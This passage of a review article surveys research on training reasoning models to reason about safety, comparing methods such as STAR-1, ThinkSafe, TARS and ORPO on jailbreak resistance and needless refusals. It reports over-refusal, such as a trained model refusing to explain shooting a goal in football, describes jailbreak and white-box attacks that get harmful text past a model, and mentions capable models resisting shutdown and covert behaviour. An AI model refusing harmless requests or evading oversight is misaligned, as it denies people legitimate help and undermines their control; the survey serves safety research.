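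Crowley wanted to stop, however, so he had a reason to report his own lapses. In deliberative alignment, the judge has to report lapses just as accurately, and the new behaviour has to carry over to situations the judge never scored. Good results on refusing harmful chat requests cannot show whether the behaviour will carry over.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They expect OpenAI's policies to keep changing and see precise obedience to the current ones partly as practice for higher-stakes situations. They also warn that the encouraging trend may not last. A more capable model could reject the goals people give it, or keep them but pursue them by acquiring resources or protecting itself from shutdown. They offer no solution but point to further research, including monitoring chains of thought for deception. OpenAI and Apollo Research later adapted the method to train models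 against covert behaviour, which tests Mowshowitz's objection more directly than refusals do.

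## What the safety reasoning needs to contain

OpenAI's experiments show that deliberative alignment works as a whole, but they show little about which parts matter. Academic groups have since rebuilt the method on open models, mostly with supervised fine-tuning alone, and varied the number of examples, the rules, the length of the reasoning and the model that writes it. Many of them started from the R1-distilled models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. These models are good at mathematics but answer many harmful requests.

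### How many examples it takes

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) published the first safety training set with long chains of thought, containing about 40,000 examples that had passed an automatic safety classifier. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples and a much stricter filter. They gathered 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. R1 then answered each request with the relevant policy in its prompt.

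GPT-4o scored every example out of 10 on whether it was safe, whether it used only the rules that applied, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

Training on those 1,000 examples raised the share of safe responses by an average of 40 percentage points across five R1-distilled models. Accuracy on mathematics, code and knowledge questions fell by an average of 1.1 points. The table compares the share of safe responses after training on different datasets.

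| Training data | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 lower-scoring examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 top-scoring examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added about 5 points or less, while switching to the best STAR-1 examples added about 25. Wang and colleagues credit the explicit policies and the strict filter. But STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, which pushes a model towards refusing, whereas SafeChain also contains harmless ones. Two models trained on STAR-1 refused 31% of XSTest's safe prompts on average. Adding harmless examples reduced this to 22%, but also lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%.

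SafeChain's filter may be another weakness. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *THINKSAFE* that it keeps a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability α, the filter keeps that prompt with probability α⁵, which is 77% when α is 95% but only 3% when α is 50%. The filter therefore discards most of the prompts the model could learn from.

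STAR-1's gains also depend on the training set-up. On StrongREJECT, Wang and colleagues cut the smallest model's unsafe responses from 82% to 7%. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, the rate fell only from 82% to 77%. Wang and colleagues updated the whole model, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This may explain the gap, although their other settings may have differed too.

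A thousand examples may also be too few to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the number of harmless examples in a set of about 1,000. With none, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time but refused 84.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. With 100, the figures were 14.3% and 31.6%. With 500, they were 73.4% and 2.0%, so the model had lost most of its protection. A larger set of 3,000 examples kept both figures low, at 10.4% and 2.4%.

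### Detailed rules or worked cases

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a model should reason from a detailed specification. It gives the example of a teacher who wants students to attack a simple practice website that the class hosts. A rule against helping with any cyberattack would block this request, while a worked case can show why the setting matters. The researchers wrote detailed rules for twelve categories of harm and compared them with a set of cases and a short instruction, such as to respect social norms and the law.

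They first put one or the other in the prompt of models with no extra training. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies.

| Model | No safety prompt | Detailed rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
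| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |

The detailed rules helped only Deepthought-8B, the one reasoning model, and made all three models less helpful on XSTest's safe prompts. Jin and colleagues suspect that long rules draw a model's attention to suspicious words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs. Cases worked better than rules for every model. But the two Llama models resisted this attack best when given neither rules nor cases, which suggests that telling a model to reason about safety can make it less safe if it hasn't learned how.

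Cases had a clearer advantage in training. The researchers fine-tuned the two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests, paired with flat refusals, reasoning from rules or reasoning from cases. Under PAIR, Llama's attack success rate was 37.1% with flat refusals, 38.0% with rules and 30.5% with cases. Deepthought's corresponding rates were 51.4%, 79.9% and 78.6%. Training on cases also reduced helpfulness less than training on rules. Flat refusals protected Deepthought far better than either kind of reasoning, but after this training both models refused many more harmless requests.

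Fine-tuning on cases still lowered the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models answered, from 88.0% to 85.2% for Llama and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought. To avoid this loss, Jin and colleagues developed case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), which applies reinforcement learning to the model's own reasoning about harmful requests. The reward is

- −1 if the model complies,
- 0 if it refuses without reasoning,
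- 1 if it reasons and then refuses,

with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. CADA reduced PAIR's success rate to 20.4% on Llama and 76.2% on Deepthought, and the models answered 89.1% and 91.2% of the safe prompts. DPO, with a reasoned reply preferred to a flat refusal, also improved both measures on both models, though by less.

The gains on over-refusal are small. Llama answers about three more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and Deepthought about six more. The reward also counts any reasoning as good reasoning. Every trained model in this last experiment used cases, so the experiment doesn't show that cases would beat rules under reinforcement learning.

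*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* argues for explicit guidance. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the STAR-1 researchers, used guidelines that mostly cover how to reason rather than which requests to refuse. The model must work in steps, consider several angles, reflect on its progress, give each step a safety score between 0 and 1, and base its final answer on the lowest score. The researchers removed the guidelines before training, as in deliberative alignment.

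They compared the resulting 8-billion-parameter model with one trained on flat refusals to the same harmful instructions. Attack success fell from 58% to 0% for requests in a cipher and from 92% to 44% for requests reworded to be persuasive. Further guidelines, including ones on the user's intent and role-play, lowered the success rate of the persuasive requests to 30%.

A smaller experiment added the parts of the reasoning in stages. The attack success rate for a collection of jailbreaks from the internet was 31.5% with flat refusals and 30.0% with step-by-step reasoning alone. Adding reflection and safety scores reduced it to 11.0%, and also requiring the answer to follow from the scores reduced it to 4.5%. Without that last requirement, the model could give its own reasoning a safety score of zero and still write the harmful answer.

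Giving these models guidance at inference time also worked well. The researchers noticed that most successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they added a guideline about this to the prompt. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 14% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 4% on the 70-billion-parameter model. With the same guideline, the rate was still 96% on the smaller model trained on flat refusals.

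The result therefore conflicts less with Jin and colleagues' findings than it seems to. They gave a long list of rules to models that hadn't been trained to use it, while this short guideline addressed a known attack and was given to models that had practised following guidelines. The result covers only attacks, so it doesn't address Jin and colleagues' complaint about harmless requests. STAR-1 is harder to reconcile with their findings because it succeeded with rules about content. The difference may be that R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning, whereas Jin and colleagues' small models wrote their own and may have applied the rules badly.

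### Short reasoning works about as well as long reasoning

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of reasoning length. They fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safe responses to harmful questions inside jailbreak templates, plus 100 harmless prompts. They compared five sets of safe responses. R1 wrote one set by default and another under instructions to look for risks and refuse immediately if it found any. GPT-4o wrote a third set with brief reasoning and a fourth that followed a template for checking the request against eight categories of harm. The fifth set had an empty chain of thought and a stock refusal. The table shows averages across the four models.

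| Reasoning in the training examples | Attack success rate | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | Accuracy on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| R1, default | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| R1, improved instructions | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Template | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| None | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

The improved, short and template versions gave similar protection, failing on 34, 41 and 25 of 600 attempts respectively. According to Zhang and colleagues, all three analyse the request, check it against a policy and decide on a response. The longer version also considers other readings of the request, such as that the user is just curious, but these rarely change the verdict.

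R1's default reasoning worked badly because of a pattern that the researchers call weak vacillation, in which the model rejects the harmful request but hesitates over harmless parts of the jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character. An automatic safety filter raised the share of such examples from 33% to 66%, because none of them is openly harmful. Removing every other kind of faulty reasoning did not lower the attack success rate, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%.

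With the reasoning left out, the attack success rate stayed at 63.3% for the smallest model but fell to 1.3% for Qwen3-14B, that model's best result. However, Qwen3-14B's score on programming problems dropped from 63.9% to 25.9%.

### Reaching a verdict before solving the problem

R1-distilled models seem able to recognise most of the harmful requests they answer. The models detected harmful intent almost perfectly when In and colleagues asked them to classify requests. One model, told to check for harm first, reasoned that writing a sexist email would be unethical, then wrote it because the user had asked. The researchers attribute this compliance to training on mathematics and code, which taught the models to restate a problem and go straight to solving it.

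Their remedy inserts a verdict between those two steps. In each training example, the model restates the request in one sentence and says whether it is harmful and why. If it is harmful, the model ends its reasoning with a fixed statement that no further thought is needed. Otherwise, R1's normal reasoning follows. The trained models used an average of only 69 tokens per query.

The table gives averages for five R1-distilled models. The harmful-answer rate covers two sets of harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

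| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | Accuracy on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.6% | 63.4% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 68.4% | 0.4% | 61.1% |
| STAR-1 | 19.9% | 27.0% | 64.3% |
| Fixed thought that the model should not answer | 8.6% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Restatement, verdict, then reasoning | 6.7% | 29.4% | 63.6% |

A fixed thought with no analysis did nearly as well as the three-step structure on harmful and harmless requests, and better than STAR-1 on harmful ones. Its main drawback was lower accuracy on mathematics and code. Removing the verdict that a request was harmful raised the rate of harmful answers from 14.3% to 31.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.8% to 15.6% on the 8-billion-parameter one. But both models gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time before safety training, so most of the improvement remained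 without the verdict.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, moved the decision earlier still. They noticed that reasoning models became much safer with their chain of thought switched off. Their method, PreSafe, trains a small classifier to predict which requests a safer model would refuse, such as the same model with reasoning off. The reasoning model then learns to reproduce that prediction from its internal representation of the prompt, before it writes anything. The training loss is

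L = L(task) + λ · L(decision)

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason about harmless ones. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises wrong predictions of the classifier's output. On the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, fine-tuning alone left attack success rates of 11.2% on StrongREJECT and 53.6% on WildJailbreak. Adding the second term reduced them to 5.4% and 18.8%.

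After PreSafe training, the same model refused 11.4% of a sample of everyday instructions, up from 4.0% before. These instructions were not chosen to sound dangerous, so the refusal rate could be higher on a test such as OR-Bench.

Longer reasoning can also make a model safer. Jiang and colleagues tested three ways of controlling R1 models' reasoning without retraining them. Skipping the chain of thought made the models safest, but keeping it very short and forcing it to continue for much longer also made them safer than the default. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gave the models a chance to detect and correct an unsafe plan.

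### Who should write the reasoning

In STAR-1 and SafeChain, the model being trained learns from another model's reasoning, while in ThinkSafe it learns from its own. Lee and colleagues add an instruction to harmful prompts only, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest without the added instruction.

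The argument for this approach starts from how far training has to move a model. Let π₀ be the original model, α the share of its responses to a prompt that pass the filter, and π₀⁺ the model's own distribution over those passing responses. For any source r that produces only passing responses,

KL(r ‖ π₀) = −log α + KL(r ‖ π₀⁺)

The first term is unavoidable. It is 0.02 if 98% of the model's responses pass and 3.0 if only 5% do. The second term is zero only if the examples follow the model's own distribution, so examples from a teacher that writes differently require a larger change to the model, which might damage its other skills. The refusal instruction also changes the distribution, but without it a model that usually complies would produce few usable refusals. On Qwen3-8B, filtering without the instruction brought no improvement.

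With the instruction, ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%, while training on STAR-1 lowered it to 24.4%. On the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, STAR-1 produced a lower rate than ThinkSafe (21.3% against 27.1%), but the model trained on it refused 12.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe. Training on STAR-1 also reduced the model's accuracy on reasoning tests by about 3 points, while ThinkSafe caused almost no loss.

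The prompts also differ in these comparisons, since ThinkSafe uses SafeChain's mixture of harmful and harmless requests. A cleaner experiment swapped training data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. A mismatch between teacher and student can therefore seriously harm reasoning even when the teacher is no larger.

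To write its own safety reasoning, a model must already know enough about safety to explain a refusal, and a model without earlier safety training may not. The filter's mistakes also end up in the training data. And because the added instruction already contains the verdict, the model practises justifying a refusal it didn't choose.

### Is deliberation what makes these models safer?

OpenAI says a model becomes safer by thinking through how its rules apply to a request, but much of the evidence from open models suggests that such detailed reasoning may not be necessary. A checklist, a one-sentence verdict and even a fixed thought each made models much more resistant to attacks, and PreSafe made its decision before any reasoning began. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* tested two methods that change a model's internal representations without any safety reasoning. Persuasive attacks succeeded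 2% and 4% of the time against these methods, compared with 26% against the paper's own reasoning method on the same Llama 3 8B model.

STAR-1 also tested training on the same examples with the chains of thought removed, leaving only the answers. The share of safe responses from three R1-distilled models fell by an average of 18.5 points, but by only 5.1 points for the largest. Ordinary chat models became safer when the reasoning was removed. One explanation is that training works best when the examples resemble the way the model will respond in use. A reasoning model will think about a harmful request before responding, and without examples of how to do that, it may reason its way to answering.

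The best reply is that these benchmarks rarely require deliberation. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 50 plainly harmful questions, some disguised by attacks. Once a model recognizes the harmful question, little deliberation is needed. The teacher's request for a practice cyberattack is different, because the answer depends on who owns the website and whether the code would work on real ones. A check against categories of harm might well react to the word "attack" without considering either point. Kim and colleagues found that their small model's safety reasoning was longer on ambiguous prompts, which fits this reply.

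The results on over-refusal only partly support the case for more detailed reasoning. The template in Zhang and colleagues' experiment led to slightly more needless refusals than the other kinds of reasoning. Models trained on 1,000 examples of the three-step structure refused far too many safe prompts, but In and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by adding examples, without making the reasoning longer. In their tests of attacks that begin innocently and escalate over several turns, models trained on brief verdicts gave harmful answers 15% of the time, compared with 22.5% for models trained on STAR-1's longer reasoning.

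XSTest, the main test of over-refusal in these studies, is too easy to settle the question, since many of its safe prompts are clearly safe once a model reads past one alarming word. A better test would be to train the same model on the same requests, once with short reasoning and once with long, and compare the results on requests where the user's purpose or setting changes the right answer.

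## Experiments that compare training with and without reasoning

Most of the open reproductions compared one kind of safety reasoning with another. To find out what reasoning adds, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they learned to reason about safety. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models differ in many other ways. University groups have come closer to isolating it, using small open models.

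### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both models should start from the same base model and learn from the same prompts in the same proportions, since a difference in the base model or the prompts can change how often a model refuses. Their rewards should also come from the same source. If people score one model's answers and a grader with written rules scores the other's, any difference between the models may be due to how they were scored.

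The amount of data also matters. SafePath, an earlier method, trains a model only to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with a one-sentence reminder about safety. It normally uses far less data than ThinkSafe, so Lee and colleagues reran it with ThinkSafe's prompts. Models trained with SafePath still gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe, so the extra data does not explain the whole gap.

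Compute is harder to match. A chain of thought can double the length of a response, so a model trained with reasoning uses more compute than one trained without it on the same number of responses. Matching the number of tokens instead would mean training the model without reasoning on more responses.

### How TARS isolates reasoning

The most complete comparison is from Kim and colleagues, who developed TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could follow instructions but had not learned to reason.

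The researchers first fine-tuned the model lightly on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful prompts. The examples did not have to be perfectly safe, because they were meant to teach the model the format and some ways of thinking about harm, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen or weaken.

The reinforcement learning stage used 2,000 prompts in five mixes, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts came from automated attacks on the fine-tuned model itself. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half came from the easier part of OR-Bench.

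For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, and the algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward was

R = f · s for harmful prompts, with s = 1 if h < 0.1 and s = 1 − h otherwise

R = f · σ(g) for harmless prompts

Here h is the highest score, from 0 to 1, that an automatic moderation service gives the answer in any category of harm. The number g is a general preference model's score for the answer, which the logistic function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Neither score covers the reasoning. The factor f is 1 if the response marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise.

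The table applies the formula to some invented scores.

| Prompt | Answer | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Stock refusal | h = 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Harmful | Refusal that explains the danger and suggests an alternative | h = 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Harmful | Partial instructions | h = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Harmless | Stock refusal | g = −2 | 0.12 |
| Harmless | Full answer | g = 2 | 0.88 |

Once all eight responses to a harmful prompt score 1, none is above average, so the model learns nothing more from that prompt, even if all eight are stock refusals. Only the harmless prompts penalize indiscriminate refusal.

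Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three other ways of training the same model on the same prompts:

- SFT on eight R1 responses per prompt, including the reasoning.
- A version of DPO that ranked eight responses with the TARS reward and trained on four pairs of better and worse ones.
- Reinforcement learning with the same reward models but no reasoning, either in this stage or in the initial fine-tuning.

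The paper calls the last of these RLHF, although no humans rated the answers. The comparison therefore tests only the effect of removing reasoning from reinforcement learning.

The researchers used the same number of responses and the same settings to train with and without reasoning. In a later test on harmful requests, the reasoning of one TARS model averaged 290 to 457 tokens, depending on the topic, and its answers averaged 165 to 609. TARS therefore probably used about twice as many tokens in training as reinforcement learning without reasoning.

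### Reasoning and reinforcement learning both helped

Kim and colleagues tested each model on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench under four kinds of attack, and on XSTest's safe prompts. Among models that complied equally often with safe prompts, those trained with TARS resisted more attacks than those trained in the other three ways.

Reinforcement learning without reasoning outperformed SFT with reasoning, so in this experiment training against a reward mattered more than having examples of careful reasoning to copy. The SFT and DPO models also changed little when the researchers raised the share of harmful prompts, so a developer could not easily make them safer by adjusting the mix of prompts.

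Kim and colleagues tried to improve SFT by keeping only the best eight of 16 responses from R1, and separately by training for longer, but neither improved the trade-off. They found that the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than the examples or the amount of training. Compared with the initial light fine-tuning, the learning rate was ten times as high in their main SFT runs and at least three times as high in the extra runs. SFT with a lower learning rate might have done better.

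*Beyond SFT* (2025) also favours reinforcement learning, here because it better preserved other skills. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on STAR-1 lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 49.2% to 47.5%. After safety training with reinforcement learning, accuracy was 49.7%.

TARS also had a better trade-off than two larger models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. These comparisons are weaker evidence that reasoning helps, because the models differ in far more than their safety training.

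The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of attack prompts with those of XSTest's safe prompts, before any response began. The two groups were furthest apart in the TARS model, which suggests that training with reasoning changes more than the text a model writes before answering. The training may also improve how the model processes prompts, although the analysis compressed the representations to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

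### The attack that reversed the order

Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer overall than SFT with reasoning, but the ranking depended on the attack. Black-box attacks use only a model's replies, while white-box attacks also use its parameters. Reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer under the black-box attack they examined separately, but SFT with reasoning was safer under one white-box attack. TARS remained the best against both.

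The table shows how the two kinds of reasoning model responded to these attacks. Both models learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Attack | Training | Responses that finished their reasoning | Attacks resisted in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | TARS | 68.7% | 92.8% |
| White-box | SFT with reasoning | 91.9% | 82.7% |
| Black-box | TARS | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Black-box | SFT with reasoning | 94.8% | 73.0% |

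The white-box attack often disrupted the reasoning format. It tried to force a harmful reply where the chain of thought should begin, because searching for a prompt that controlled the final answer would have taken too much computation. Sometimes the TARS model wrote harmful text in place of its reasoning, marked the reasoning as finished, and then gave a safe answer. The test scored only that answer. A model without reasoning writes a single reply, so it cannot follow harmful text with a separate safe answer.

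The reversal may therefore reflect what the attack targeted as much as how well the models had learned to recognise harm. An attacker with more computing power could target the final answer. The score also excludes harmful text in the chain of thought, which anyone running an open model can read.

### Harmful prompts alone produced blanket refusal

In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests as well.

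When asked how to shoot a goal in football, the resulting model reasoned that it should not explain how to injure another player. It concluded that instructions would be risky even if the user meant a video game, and offered to discuss the rules instead. Another model, whose initial fine-tuning had included examples with empty reasoning, skipped the reasoning and gave a stock refusal. A TARS model trained on an even mix answered the question, though its advice to aim for the top of the crossbar was poor.

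The first of these models refused needlessly because of its reasoning. A chain of thought does not prevent over-refusal if the reward never penalises needless refusals.

Heavier initial fine-tuning, with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data, led to a worse trade-off after reinforcement learning. The researchers think this made the model too confident in one way of reasoning, leaving it less to explore. Using the preference model to score answers to harmful prompts gave a similar trade-off to the split reward but over a narrower range, so developers had less freedom to choose a safer model. Adding the suspicious-sounding OR-Bench prompts reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe.

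### Supervised, reasoning-based and preference training on three models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, researchers at Macquarie University fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They compared ordinary SFT, SFT with a chain of thought explaining why each request was safe or harmful, and the preference method ORPO.

The two SFT versions used the same 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. ORPO trains on a better and a worse answer to each prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of human preferences. Comparing the two SFT versions is cleaner, since any advantage of ORPO could come from its data.

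| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
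| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning to SFT reduced needless refusals in all three models and made them more resistant to StrongREJECT's attacks. It made much less difference on WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide a harmful request inside an elaborate scenario. One such prompt asked for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined a crowd on 6 January. The Llama model reasoned that the request was creative and persuasive, classified it as safe, and wrote the posts.

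Every model resisted attacks best when trained with ORPO. Llama also refused the fewest safe prompts with ORPO, so ORPO beat SFT with reasoning on all three measures there. Gemma and Qwen refused fewer safe prompts after SFT with reasoning, so the better method for them depends on how a developer weighs successful attacks against refusals of safe prompts.

TARS and this study complement each other, because each leaves out one of the four combinations of training and reasoning.

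| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | *Beyond Shallow Alignment* | Both studies |
| Preferences or rewards | Both studies | TARS |

In both studies, models trained on preferences or rewards without reasoning resisted attacks better overall than models trained by imitation with reasoning. This makes it hard to argue that preference-based training is the main reason chat models are vulnerable. TARS also reports that reasoning can further improve reinforcement learning.

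Hu and colleagues, whose dataset the Macquarie researchers used for SFT, also combined preferences with reasoning. Their version of DPO calculates one loss for the chain of thought and another for the answer, then adds them:

loss = w₁ · loss(reasoning) + w₂ · loss(answer)

A developer can therefore give more weight to the part at fault. For example, if sound reasoning leads to an unsafe answer, the developer can give more weight to the answer. Ordinary DPO treats the whole response as one unit.

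### Where each method puts the refusal

The Macquarie researchers also looked at how each model in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* produces a refusal. They used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. While the model processed the harmful prompt, they replaced the activations of one layer or component with those from the harmless prompt. They then measured

effect = (L(patched) − L(harmful)) / (L(harmless) − L(harmful))

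where L is the gap between the model's scores for the likeliest refusing token and the likeliest complying token. An effect of 1 means that changing this one part makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt. An effect of 0 means that the part has no influence on the choice, and a negative effect means that it was holding the refusal back.

In Llama, the strongest component after SFT was an attention head in layer 30, with an effect of −0.33. After SFT with reasoning, it was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with an effect of 0.90. An MLP is a block that processes each token's activations separately. ORPO spread the influence over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the influence fairly evenly over all the components tested, while SFT with reasoning concentrated it in MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the most influence under all three methods.

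Training with reasoning also changed the refusal direction in the models' activations. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along this direction peaked in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

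This is fairly good evidence that learning to explain a refusal changes the internal process behind it, though the measurements may miss part of that process. The Gemma and Qwen models wrote a chain of thought for every prompt, and the researchers removed it to identify which answers were refusals.

### Three properties that no method combined

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* proposes three properties of good safety training. Refusals should not depend on only a few components, which an attacker could disable. Making the model safer should not damage its other abilities. And developers should be able to correct its safety behaviour with small, local changes.

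The researchers added the refusal direction to the models' activations at several strengths and measured attack success and accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions. On Llama, adding it at moderate strength reduced accuracy from about 30% to between 0% and 4% after every kind of training. On Gemma trained with reasoning, adding it at a higher strength cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2% without reducing accuracy. That model was easy to correct, but its refusals depended heavily on a few MLPs.

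Gemma trained with ORPO had the opposite profile. Its refusals were spread out, but it refused almost a third of XSTest's safe prompts. Pushing whole layers away from refusal lowered that rate to 20.4%, while changing a single attention head raised it slightly.

No method had all three properties on any of the models. The paper calls this a trilemma, but testing three methods on three models of similar size can't establish that the properties inherently conflict. The study also did not test preference training with reasoning, the combination closest to TARS.

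### The opening sentence can distort the comparison

Training with reasoning also puts the refusal later in the training example. An ordinary SFT example starts with "I'm sorry, but I can't", while an example with reasoning discusses the request first. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that this change in position can matter a great deal.

They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They varied the stock refusal while keeping the requests the same and the wording of the explanations as similar as possible. The explanations were part of the answer, so none of the models learned a separate chain of thought. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. MaliciousInstruct is a set of plainly harmful requests.

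| Answers to harmful training requests | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 2% | 48% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 4% | 60% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 71% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 5% | 80% |

Adding reasons after a stock refusal did not help. Moving the refusal after the reasons raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 60%, and removing it raised the share to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly. On four harder sets of harmful and adversarial prompts, the model trained on reasons alone gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on a refusal followed by reasons.

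A harmless opening had a similar effect. When every explanation started with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening encourages a model to link particular words in the prompt with a standard response.

They tested this by adding the stock refusal only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of safe prompts containing it, compared with 88% when no example included a stock refusal. Its compliance with safe prompts about drugs did not change, and its compliance with those containing "kill" fell by only 2 points.

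Some of the drop in needless refusals in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* may therefore come from where the refusal appears rather than from the reasoning before it. A better control would delay the refusal by a similar amount without giving reasons. This problem is less likely to affect the reinforcement learning stage of the TARS comparison, where the models write their own responses, though they all first learned from R1's examples.

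### Switching the chain of thought on and off

Some models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing any parameters. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four sizes of Qwen3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
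|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning made models of every size less safe, although the difference for the largest model could be due to chance. The increase in harmful output was larger, at 5.2 to 13.4 points, when counting harmful text in the chain of thought as well as in the answer.

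Latif and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that started from the same pretrained model. After all stages of training, the ordinary chat version gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test, and the reasoning version gave them to 7.6%. The versions had different training data and goals, so reasoning may not be the cause. Neither test measured needless refusals, so reasoning might also have made the models more helpful without the tests showing it.

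In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on difficult harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that tend to attract refusals. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, most responses had the same outcome with reasoning on as with it off. Reasoning did not improve any model's responses to both types of prompt. With reasoning on, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, while the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, refused both more often.

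OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, so it may have learned to look for reasons to refuse when it reasons, while the other models had learned mainly to solve the user's problem. One model is not enough to confirm this explanation.

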